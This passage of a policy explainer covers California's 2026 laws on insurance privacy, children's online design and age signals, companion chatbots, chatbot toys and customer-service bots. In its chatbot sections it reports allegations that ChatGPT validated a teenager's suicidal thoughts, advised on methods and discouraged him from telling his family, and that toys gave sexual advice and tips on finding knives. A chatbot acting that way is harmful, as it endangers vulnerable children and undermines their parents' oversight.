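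Insurance associations said they supported strong privacy rules for their industry but called the bill's standards "fundamentally unachievable". They objected most to the bill treating internal use of data the same as outside sharing, which they said would make it stricter than European law. Independent agents complained that a small local agency would have the same duties as a global insurer.

Lawmakers conceded a good deal between June and August:

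| Issue | Bill in mid-June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes the law doesn't list | Consent needed to collect, use or share data | Consent needed mainly to share data |
| Sensitive data | Only for insurance transactions | Other disclosed purposes too, unless the customer opts out |
| Private lawsuits | Also over consent, retention and retaliation | Access, correction, underwriting explanations and unlawful disclosure |
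| Independent agents | Same duties as insurers | Fewer duties if they use data only to arrange or service coverage |
| Commissioner's regulations | Exempt from the usual public process | No exemption |

In August, lawmakers also delayed the start to July 2028 and dropped a right to correct or delete publicly available information, according to the California Hospital Association's *Assembly Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026). Some lawmakers still opposed the bill, which passed the Assembly 59 to 16 and won final Senate approval 30 to 10, according to LegiScan's *CA SB354*.

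Insurance associations also pointed to a national model law being drafted for states to adopt, which they said would make privacy rules more uniform and compliance cheaper. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are state regulators, expects to finish updating its privacy model, Model 672, in 2027. SB 354 predates that update, though some of its older provisions, including the duty to explain adverse decisions, come from a model the NAIC wrote around 1980. If the new model differs much from SB 354, national insurers may need separate procedures for California. The Commissioner could reduce some of the differences through regulations, but Lara's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably write most of them.

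## What must online services do for children?

From January 1, 2027, online services that children are likely to use must give users under 18 strong privacy settings and take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to them (AB 2246). Platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube may not show personalized feeds or autoplay videos to anyone under 16 (AB 1709). Google, Meta and TikTok have sued to block AB 1709. Phones and computers will send apps the user's age group, under a 2025 law that AB 1856 amends.

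Newsom signed the three laws on September 10 as part of a package of 13. The package also includes AB 2, which sets a liability rule for large social media companies, and two chatbot laws, SB 1119 and SB 867. Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026) also mentions a law that lets families refuse school-issued laptops.

### The 2022 law that courts partly blocked

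California first tried to regulate the design of these services with the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which it modeled on a British code. The Act covered services that children were likely to use, even those built mainly for adults. Businesses had to assess a new service's risks to children before launching it and plan how to reduce them. The Act also limited what they could do with children's data.

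NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect. A district judge blocked the entire Act, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026). In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on risk assessments but told the judge to reconsider the rest. The judge again blocked large parts of the Act, and in 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed some of that order.

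The risk assessment requirement failed under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. A business had to report whether its service could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content" and then plan to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit concluded that this forced companies to give opinions about lawful content and pushed them to censor it. The state could have protected children in ways that burdened speech less, such as encouraging voluntary content filters.

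Several data rules failed instead because the court found them too vague. For example, one rule let a business profile a child if it showed a compelling reason that this was in "the best interests of children". Those interests may differ between a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old, and a company could not easily predict what a court would accept.

Other parts of the Act survived because NetChoice had asked the court to strike them down for everyone, and the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice had not met the demanding standard for such a challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court required challengers to address the full range of situations a law covers and to weigh its unconstitutional uses against its lawful ones.

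### What AB 2246 requires

AB 2246 repeals the 2022 Act and replaces it with a version designed to avoid these problems. Assembly Member Buffy Wicks wrote both. The enacted text in CalMatters' bill database contains no risk assessment requirement and no "best interests" test.

The new law applies to businesses large enough for the CCPA to cover. Signs that children are likely to use a service include advertising aimed at them, evidence that many of them already use it, and features such as cartoons or celebrities that appeal to them. A business that runs such a service must:

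- estimate users' ages, or give everyone the protections meant for children;
- set children's privacy settings to a high level by default;
- write its terms and policies in language that suits the children likely to use the service;
- show a child clearly when a parent or anyone else is monitoring their activity or tracking their location;
- provide tools that help children and parents use their privacy rights and report concerns.

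The business may not collect, sell, share or keep a child's personal information unless the service needs it or one of several CCPA exceptions applies. It also may not use "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate people's choices) to get unnecessary information from children or make them give up privacy protections.

AB 2246 also restricts profiling, meaning automated analysis that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's interests or behavior. A business may profile a child by default only if it has appropriate safeguards and the profiling is necessary either for a service the child is knowingly using or for the child's safety, privacy or education. The enacted text has no exception for consent, although Mondaq (2026) describes one.

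Finally, businesses must take reasonable steps to prevent four kinds of harm:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy rights that the law protects;
- illegal discrimination.

Much of this wording resembles ordinary negligence law, which judges apply routinely, so it should be harder to attack as vague. AB 2246 states that this duty does not require businesses to monitor or remove other people's posts, or to rank content in a particular way. This limit helps protect the law from a First Amendment challenge but also gives companies a defense when the harm comes from the posts themselves.

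Lawmakers changed the bill after June. The earlier draft banned profiling by default with no exceptions, as well as data uses that would cause an average child "significant mental suffering or distress". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that platforms use profiling to keep harmful content away from teenagers. They also pointed out that the Ninth Circuit had found similar wording about mental suffering vague. The final law allows profiling for safety and replaces the disputed phrase. It also repeals the 2022 Act, which the draft would have left in place.

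### Contracts and penalties

A child can void any provision of a contract, including terms of service, that they or a parent entered into "as a result of a design feature" of a service. For instance, if a teenager accepted terms that require private arbitration because of a misleading screen, they could try to void that clause and go to court instead.

The scope of this right is unclear because every online sign-up depends on some design feature, even if it is only a button. A broad reading could let children void almost any online agreement, so companies will probably argue that the rule covers only features that influenced the child's decision to agree.

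AB 2246 sets penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, twice the amounts in the 2022 Act. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. The 2022 Act gave businesses 90 days to fix a problem and avoid liability, but AB 2246 does not. Public prosecutors can now sue, not only the Attorney General, so a company may face a case even if the Attorney General doesn't bring one. Families cannot sue for damages under AB 2246.

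### How a phone will tell apps a user's age

AB 2246 and AB 1709 both rely on the Digital Age Assurance Act, which the legislature passed in 2025 as AB 1043. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) shows the Act as amended. It works like this:

1. **Setup.** The operating system asks an adult account holder for the age or birth date of the device's main user.
2. **Age bracket.** The system puts the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
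3. **Request.** When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or app store.
4. **Use.** The developer must treat the bracket as the main evidence of the user's age, unless it has clear and convincing information of its own that the user's age is different.

Companies can often avoid duties under children's privacy laws by not finding out how old their users are. But a developer that receives a user's age bracket cannot later claim that it did not know it was serving a child.

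No one has to upload an identity document, and children don't need a parent's consent to download apps, as EPIC pointed out. This protects privacy but makes the system easy to fool, because a 14-year-old who sets up a phone alone can enter an adult's birth date. Developers that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable under the Act for a wrong signal.

AB 1856 fixes a drafting mistake in the 2025 law by removing its definition of a "user" as a child who was the main user of a device. Taken literally, that definition made every user a child and left no way to declare that a device belonged to an adult, according to Mondaq. AB 1856 also limits the setup duty to operating systems that have an account setup feature and bars anyone from requesting a person's age bracket unless a law requires it.

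The bill also exempts providers of open-source operating systems, which anyone may copy and modify. An earlier draft would have required browsers and websites to collect ages too. The EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the exemption but argued that the wider age checks would threaten free speech, privacy and security. Lawmakers dropped browsers and websites from the final version.

### What AB 1709 bans

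AB 1709 began as a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and other advocates persuaded lawmakers to regulate the platforms' design instead. The final text lets children under 16 have an account if the platform gives them no "addictive features" (GovBuddy, *AB 1709*, 2026). Otherwise, the platform must delete the account and the personal information associated with it.

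The law lists two addictive features, autoplay and an "addictive feed", but doesn't define autoplay. A feed is addictive if it uses information about a user or their device to recommend or rank posts from other people. The Attorney General can add features by regulation. The statute's definition doesn't include push notifications or infinite scroll, though some summaries list them.

Children under 16 can still see:

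- posts from people they have chosen to follow;
- results for their searches, if the platform doesn't keep the search terms linked to them or their device;
- private messages;
- the next item in an existing series from the same creator.

Videos from creators they follow, or next in a series, may not start automatically.

The law covers companies of any size whose websites or apps offer an addictive feature as a significant part of the service. It excludes cloud storage feeds and sites where users interact only to buy and sell things or write reviews. A streaming service that makes its own shows has no feed of users' posts, but the law might still cover it because of its autoplay. The service could argue that its autoplay doesn't fit the law's general description of addictive features as "psychologically exploitative" and likely to lead to compulsive use.

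Before showing anyone a personalized feed or autoplay, a platform must check their age using the device's age signal under the Digital Age Assurance Act. If it can't, it must use the method in SB 976, a 2024 law on addictive feeds. SB 976 leaves the details to the Attorney General's regulations, so its method could be more intrusive than the age signal.

Penalties are up to $25,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one. Courts must consider the platform's size, how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and whether the company tried in good faith to comply.

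AB 1709 also creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission with seven unpaid members. The governor appoints four, and the Attorney General and the leaders of the two houses appoint one each. The commission must report every year. It can advise on age checks, harmful design and how age limits affect different groups of young people, but it cannot make rules or punish companies.

| | AB 2246 | AB 1709 | Digital Age Assurance Act, as amended by AB 1856 |
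|---|---|---|---|
| Users affected | Under 18 | Under 16, plus age checks for others | All ages |
| Who must comply | Businesses under the CCPA whose online services children are likely to use | Platforms with personalized feeds or autoplay | Operating system providers, app stores and app developers |
| Maximum penalty per child for negligence | $5,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| Maximum penalty per child for an intentional or knowing violation | $15,000 | $50,000 | $7,500 |
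| Who can sue | Attorney General and public prosecutors | Attorney General and local public prosecutors | Attorney General |

### An example: a 14-year-old's phone

Suppose a parent sets up a new phone for a 14-year-old in January 2027 and enters the correct birth date.

1. **Video app.** The teenager downloads a video app, which learns that the user is between 13 and 15. It can't offer a personalized feed or autoplay, even if the parent would allow them. The teenager can still search for videos and follow creators.
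2. **Game.** A large company's game has cartoon characters that appeal to children, so AB 2246 applies. The game must start with strong privacy settings. It can't collect the phone's precise location by default unless it strictly needs it, and it must show when it is doing so.
3. **Family tracking.** The parent uses an app to follow the phone's location. If AB 2246 covers the app, it must make the tracking obvious to the teenager.
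4. **Sixteenth birthday.** AB 1709's ban no longer applies, but SB 976 still requires a parent's consent for a personalized feed until the teenager turns 18. AB 2246 also applies until then.

The result could be different for a phone that the family set up in 2026. The operating system's provider has until July 1, 2027 to offer a way to enter the user's age, but AB 1709 takes effect six months earlier. During those six months, a platform may receive no age signal from the phone and have to use SB 976's method.

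If a teenager borrows an adult's phone, a video app on it will receive the adult's age bracket. The Digital Age Assurance Act does not make companies liable for that. But if the teenager logs into an account that contains clear evidence of their age, the app's developer must rely on that evidence instead of the age bracket sent by the phone.

### The case for the laws, and how strong the evidence is

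The advocacy group Children Now sponsored AB 2246. The American Academy of Pediatrics supported it, arguing that limits on reusing children's data would reduce targeted advertising, manipulation and long-term surveillance. Common Sense Media, which advises parents about media and technology, was one of three sponsors of AB 1709. Its founder, James Steyer, said in the group's *Statement on California Senate Judiciary Passage of AB 1709* (2026) that the bill "goes after the design, not the speech."

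According to the legislature's findings in AB 1709, which cite internal company documents, employees compared their products to slot machines, and increasing the time young people spent on them was a central business goal. The documents are good evidence of what companies wanted and knew, but they don't show how much the new law will help. Many of the studies in the findings link heavy social media use to anxiety, depression or poor sleep without establishing that it caused them. The legislature also blames infinite scroll and notifications, which the law doesn't regulate for now.

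Another state law, AB 56, requires many platforms to show a warning from January. The warning, quoted in a tracker by the law firm Orrick, is more cautious than the findings. It says that social media may benefit some young users but "has not been proven safe".

### Meta's objection about personalization

Meta said personalized feeds help teenagers connect with family and friends and explore their interests. It also uses personalization to give teenagers age-appropriate content.

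AB 1709 partly addresses the second point. A platform can use a signal that someone is a minor to choose what to show them without making the feed "addictive" under the law, so it could remove violent videos for everyone under 16. It would have more difficulty tailoring a feed to an individual child, such as by showing fewer dieting videos to someone who had watched many, unless the child asked for that.

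The first point is stronger. A teenager who is curious about astronomy will have to search for it or already know whom to follow. Some teenagers will miss things they would have enjoyed or learned from.

However, Meta had already agreed to offer teenagers a feed without algorithmic recommendations when it settled claims by California and other states in August 2026 that its platforms harmed children. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026) reports that parents will be able to make this feed the default, and that users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day. The settlement, which needed court approval, weakens any claim that Meta couldn't run a service without personalized feeds, although it leaves the choice to families and AB 1709 does not.

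### The civil-liberties objection to age checks

The EFF argues that AB 1709 is still a ban in practice. After lawmakers softened AB 1709, the EFF's *Amending AB 1709 Doesn't Fix It* (2026) warned that the bill threatened the privacy and free speech of all Californians. Whether children lose access will depend on the platforms, because a company that thinks a separate version for younger teenagers is too expensive can delete their accounts instead.

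A platform must check every user's age, including adults', before offering a personalized feed. Silberling reports in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law* that Rindala Alajaji of the EFF said the checks would make platforms collect more information from every user and would make it harder to stay anonymous.

This objection is weaker when the phone's signal works, since an age bracket reveals little about a person and requires no identity document. When a platform has to use the backup method instead, it might collect more personal information. The Attorney General could reduce this problem by writing rules that favor methods that collect very little.

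### What courts have decided about similar feeds

SB 976 defines addictive feeds in much the same way as AB 1709, but it lets parents consent to them. NetChoice challenged SB 976 as well. In December 2024 Judge Edward Davila blocked some of the law's other provisions, including limits on notifications, but not its restrictions on feeds. The Ninth Circuit largely agreed in September 2025.

The Ninth Circuit also ruled that NetChoice could not bring the feeds case on its members' behalf. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own suits that November, according to the Daily Journal (2025). On August 6, 2026, the court rejected arguments that their feeds were protected speech, according to EPIC (2026), which supported the state in the case. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* describes the judge's view that the First Amendment doesn't protect algorithms that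 predict what users will find interesting.

The dispute is about what a feed expresses. TikTok compares its recommendations to a bookstore's editorial judgment in choosing what to sell. The state's supporters say these systems show whatever will keep someone watching, regardless of what a post is about. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as expression, but left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are also expression. The Ninth Circuit will probably hear the SB 976 appeal in spring 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

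### The lawsuits against AB 1709

The same three companies sued over AB 1709 on November 4, 2026, in separate federal cases. They argue that it violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. TikTok also says that the terms "autoplay" and "reasonable measures" are too vague.

TikTok's complaint gives the example of a mother who has linked her account to her 15-year-old's, set a 30-minute daily limit and decided that a personalized feed of musicians and science educators is good for her daughter. AB 1709 doesn't let her make that choice.

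This is probably the companies' best argument. If a judge decides that personalized feeds are speech, the state may have to show that it could not protect children with a less restrictive law, and the companies can point to SB 976 as one. If the judge treats feeds as a product feature, as in the SB 976 case, the lack of parental choice matters much less.

On December 3, California's lawyers told a federal judge that the state would not voluntarily delay enforcement. They argued that the companies had waited too long to sue and seek an order blocking the law (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*). The companies sued eight weeks after Newsom signed the bill and eight weeks before it was due to take effect.

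According to da Costa's *Meta, Google, and TikTok Sue California Over Teen Social Media Law*, each company is suing over its own services, so if one wins, other platforms would probably still have to comply. The article also found no reported challenge to the age checks. Californians might therefore have to prove their age group to use YouTube or Instagram even if Google and Meta win the right to show personalized feeds to children.

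## What must makers and operators of chatbots do?

From July 1, 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must limit that use by default, respond to signs of suicide risk and assess new chatbots for danger before releasing them (SB 1119). On January 1 of that year, SB 867 begins a four-year ban on toys with built-in companion chatbots. AB 1609, which takes effect the same day, makes the largest businesses give customers a way to reach a person and bars them from passing off a chatbot as human.

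Newsom signed AB 1609 on September 28, 2026, 18 days after the two children's bills.

### What California did in 2025

California's first companion chatbot law was SB 243, which Newsom signed on October 13, 2025. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company that offers such a chatbot must:

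- tell users it is not human if a reasonable person could be misled;
- have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- report each year, from July 1, 2027, how many crisis referrals it made.

If the company knew a user was a minor, it also had to take reasonable measures against sexual images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

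On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of behavior such as encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations or putting flattery ahead of the facts. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but feared that the bill could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

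His concern was reasonable because a chatbot can produce almost any text, so a company could rarely promise that a harmful answer was unforeseeable. Opponents cited weight-loss tips, which might help most users but encourage an eating disorder that a user had not disclosed.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, blamed its veto on lobbying by the technology industry. Her office pointed out in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) that OpenAI announced plans for erotica within a day of the veto. Those plans were for verified adults, so the risk to children depended on how well OpenAI checked ages.

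### How Adam Raine's death shaped the 2026 bill

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that over several months ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. Senator Steve Padilla cited the case in an August 2025 letter urging colleagues to pass SB 243 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025)). In his veto message, Newsom promised to work on another bill in 2026, which became SB 1119, or "Adam's Law".

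Several of its provisions closely match the family's allegations. Companies must take reasonable measures so that a chatbot does not discourage a child from telling an adult about a safety concern, and must keep records of conversations that show a risk of serious self-harm.

The bill also grew out of a proposed ballot measure. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI merged their competing initiatives. Other child-safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and Children Now said the merged measure had "numerous loopholes". The measure's backers put it on hold, and lawmakers used its framework for SB 1119 and a matching Assembly bill, AB 2023, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

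Lawmakers set AB 2023 aside on August 30 (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026). SB 1119 passed the next day, 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*).

### Who must follow SB 1119

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines an "operator" as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. The law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational settings and employers that offer one only to their staff.

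An operator must either find out users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. To find out ages, it must use the device signal that AB 1856 refined, or the backup method in SB 976 if there is no signal. If it protects everyone instead, an adult faces the same time limits as a child until the operator actually knows that the user is an adult.

A company that bars children avoids most of SB 1119's requirements, although it must still check ages and explain publicly how it does so. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, announced a ban on users under 18 in 2025. If many others do the same, SB 1119 could produce part of the result Newsom feared from AB 1064, though companies would be choosing to bar children rather than doing so because compliance is nearly impossible.

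### The risk assessment before release

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to children, an operator must assess the risk of the four kinds of harm that AB 2246 requires online services to prevent. It must summarize its test results and describe its methods. If it used only publicly available tests, it must justify not designing its own. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found.

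The operator doesn't have to publish the assessment. It must publish a child safety policy, but the policy only has to describe its protections in general terms. A chatbot already on the market in July 2027 needs no assessment until the operator changes it substantially. Companies update their chatbots often, so most chatbots will probably need an assessment before long.

### Protections for children

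Operators must turn on these settings for users under 18, and only a parent can change them:

- no push notifications;
- no more than one hour in a single session;
- no more than two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots;
- no "persistent conversational memory", meaning use of earlier conversations in later ones.

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. A 17-year-old who uses a chatbot for homework could therefore reach the daily limit with no way to extend it.

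The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can reopen a saved conversation if the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The wording also seems to let an operator turn on memory by default for this age group if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to dangerous topics.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior toward a child. Besides encouraging self-harm and engaging in sexual content, these include:

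- encouraging drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others;
- trying to diagnose or treat a health condition, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device;
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- expressing romantic interest or claiming a special understanding of the child;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- flattering the child excessively or discouraging breaks;
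- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going;
- helping the child get around parental controls or hide their use.

SB 1119 differs from AB 1064 mainly in its "reasonable measures" standard. An operator that took sensible steps to prevent harmful answers does not violate SB 1119 just because its chatbot gives one. This makes it more practical to offer chatbots to teenagers, but a family that sues will have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, which may require expert evidence about how the system works.

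SB 1119 also prohibits operators from selling personal information they gather from a child through the chatbot or using it to build an advertising profile. They can still show labeled advertisements based on an interest the child expresses in the current session. A teenager who asks about running shoes could see an advertisement for them, but the operator could not save that interest to target advertisements to the teenager later.

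### What happens in a crisis

Operators need a written protocol for children who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, and it must include a clear referral to a crisis service. If an operator decides that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must do at least one of two things:

1. notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child in serious danger, and tell the child that it is doing so;
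2. give the child a quick way to connect directly with the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.

Padilla's office said the bill requires operators to notify a parent in such a case, but the text lets them choose the crisis line instead. The June version was stricter and required them, by default, to notify linked parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm.

Notice becomes mandatory, where practicable, if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. In that case, or after a parental notice about an imminent threat, the operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Those records could be important evidence in a lawsuit, since parents may not know what a chatbot told their child.

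### The independent audit

An outside auditor must check whether the operator has followed the law and tested its protections. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before release for chatbots that come out later. Later audits are due every two years, or sooner if a planned change would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

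The public will see only a high-level summary, which the operator must post within 90 days of receiving the report. The Attorney General gets a more detailed summary within 30 business days and can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit rules. Because Newsom signed AB 1405, the version that should apply is the one that leaves auditors' independence and qualifications to other law, including AB 1405's registry of AI auditors.

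### Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for them, can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

Families can sue under SB 1119 over failures in crisis handling, default settings, notices and the measures against harmful behavior. The law doesn't let them sue just because a company skipped a risk assessment or audit, or misused a child's data. It doesn't affect other legal claims, so a family could also bring a product liability case, as the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy did against Character.AI.

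### When the rules start

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 1119's age rules, SB 867's toy ban and AB 1609 take effect; SB 243's extra duties toward known minors end |
| July 1, 2027 | SB 1119's risk assessments, child protections, crisis rules and advertising limits begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the Attorney General to set up a complaint system for companion chatbots |
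| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots |
| January 1, 2031 | Toy ban expires |
| January 1, 2032 | Audit exemption for smaller companies ends |

As the first two rows show, SB 1119 repeals SB 243's break reminders and its rule on sexual images for minors six months before the replacements start, apparently because of a drafting mistake. Children will lack these protections, which they had in 2026, during those six months, but SB 243's suicide protocol and its notice that the chatbot isn't human will remain in force.

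### What supporters and opponents wanted from SB 1119

The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless amended. By July the Chamber's coalition had a long list of objections, and lawmakers accepted many of them. They replaced annual audits with audits every two years and annual risk assessments with one before each major release. They also dropped explicit punitive damages and a ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses, which companies thought too subjective. The final wording refers to praise "disproportionate to the context", which still calls for judgment.

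The coalition said that a standard of "severe" psychological harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much. Lawmakers kept the wording, which AB 2246 shares.

TechNet complained that SB 243 and SB 1119 would impose two sets of duties toward minors. Repealing the older set largely resolves that complaint. The group also argued that fixed time limits made little sense for a teenager using a general assistant for school. Lawmakers kept the limits. They also tightened the June version's rule on notifications, which had required turning them off only during certain hours.

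Some child-safety groups thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted language from a New York bill based on AB 1064, and a teachers' union, CFT, asked for a ban on simulating friendship or affection. The final law covers romance and emotional reliance but still lets a chatbot act like a friend. Oakland Privacy wanted the protections to cover adults too. The committee's list of deaths supports that view because it includes a 23-year-old Texan who died after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT.

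OpenAI had praised SB 243 and also supported SB 1119. In a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the company defended memory as a safety feature that helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns over time. This is plausible, but memory can also deepen a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. The June version of the bill would have required deletion of children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory, so the final text is much closer to what OpenAI wanted.

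Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to lobby Newsom before the vote, but it was unclear whether the lobbying affected the bill. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly the week before. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and break reminders, on August 18, so the law may require less new work from OpenAI than from some competitors.

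### SB 867: no companion chatbots in toys

SB 867 prohibits anyone from making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or offering one to a retailer. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Families can keep toys they already own, but the law makes no exception for secondhand sales or shops' existing stock.

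The law sets no fine of its own. It relies on SB 243's right to sue, so an injured person can seek at least $1,000 per violation. WilmerHale did not count this as a new private right to sue, presumably because SB 243 had already created it.

Padilla, who wrote the bill, said companies were marketing these toys to children as young as three. He told lawmakers about toys that had given explicit sexual advice and tips on finding knives and matches at home. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) also cited the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization that tested four toys on the market. Three used some version of OpenAI's technology, even though OpenAI bars children under 13 from using its models.

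This evidence shows that companies had put chatbots into young children's toys without reliable safeguards. It doesn't show how often the toys fail or how many children they have harmed, and the deaths the committee described involved teenagers using apps. The evidence supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one.

Children Now sponsored SB 867, and California pediatricians supported it. The Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association opposed it. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argued that the ban would deny children useful technology and discourage investment. Safety rules like those in SB 1119 would be milder than a ban, but they suit teenagers better than a three-year-old, who can't read a warning or call a crisis line. The Assembly passed the ban 74 to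 1 (LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026)).

### AB 1609: reaching a person in customer service

AB 1609 bars businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally from claiming that a customer service chatbot is human. They must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) also requires them to provide a simple way to ask for a human agent during business hours.

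After such a request, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Once an agent answers, the business must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. A company without telephone support doesn't have to create it, but it must give customers another prompt way to reach a person. Hospitals' health care communications, credit reporting agencies and some regulated telephone and water services are exempt.

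Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A single $10,000 penalty would be small for a business this large, but if a court counted each affected customer as a separate violation, failing 1,000 customers could cost almost $10 million. A business can defend itself by showing that it used commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance.

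The Communications Workers of America's District 9, a sponsor of the bill, and other unions argued that companies use chatbots to replace skilled agents and leave customers stuck in loops. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) cited one company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Only 16 percent of that group would wait 11 minutes or more, so the law's 15-minute target is longer than most of them would wait.

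An earlier version required a connection within five minutes, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized as too rigid. Internet Works, a trade group, warned that strict deadlines would push agents to hurry and that companies might drop useful chatbots to avoid having to provide human support. The appointment option reduces the pressure to hurry. A large company would gain little by dropping its chatbot, because the duty to provide a human agent also covers its telephone service.

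### Three chatbots that test the definitions

A bot that a bank uses only for customer service is not a companion chatbot, but AB 1609 covers it if the bank's revenue is above $500 million. Because AB 1609 defines "services" as ones customers pay for, a bank might dispute whether the law covers questions about a free checking account. The bank could lose the customer service exception if it gave its bot a personality and encouraged customers to chat about their lives. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that even repeated customer service conversations might raise doubts about what counts as a sustained relationship.

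**A general assistant used for companionship.** According to the Assembly committee, ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how a company markets it. TechNet also read the definition as covering general assistants. The exception for productivity tools again applies only to bots with no other use. An operator that turns off memory for children, as SB 1119 requires, might argue that its assistant can no longer sustain a relationship and so falls outside the law. Accepting that argument would defeat the law's purpose, and a court would probably look at what the product can do with memory on.

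SB 867 bans a doll for six-year-olds that uses a language model to chat freely and remembers the child from one day to the next. A doll that plays a few recorded phrases is legal because its responses don't adapt. Mattel's 2015 Hello Barbie chose from thousands of scripted lines but could mention details a child had told it weeks earlier, so a court would have to decide whether its replies were "adaptive" and "human-like" enough for the ban to apply. A doll made and marketed only for adult collectors would not be a toy under SB 867, even if it had the same chatbot as the banned doll.

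## What may employers leave to software, and whom may they watch?

In October 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated most uses of software to manage workers. Less than a year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 947. Starting July 1, 2027, it bars employers from disciplining or firing an employee based solely on software. If an employer relies mainly on software for the decision, a person must check the result. Two other new laws limit monitoring starting January 1, 2027. AB 1883 bans AI tools that read employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 bans most surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

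Newsom signed all three on September 30, 2026, a day after President Trump announced a voluntary accord on AI among technology leaders, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 7

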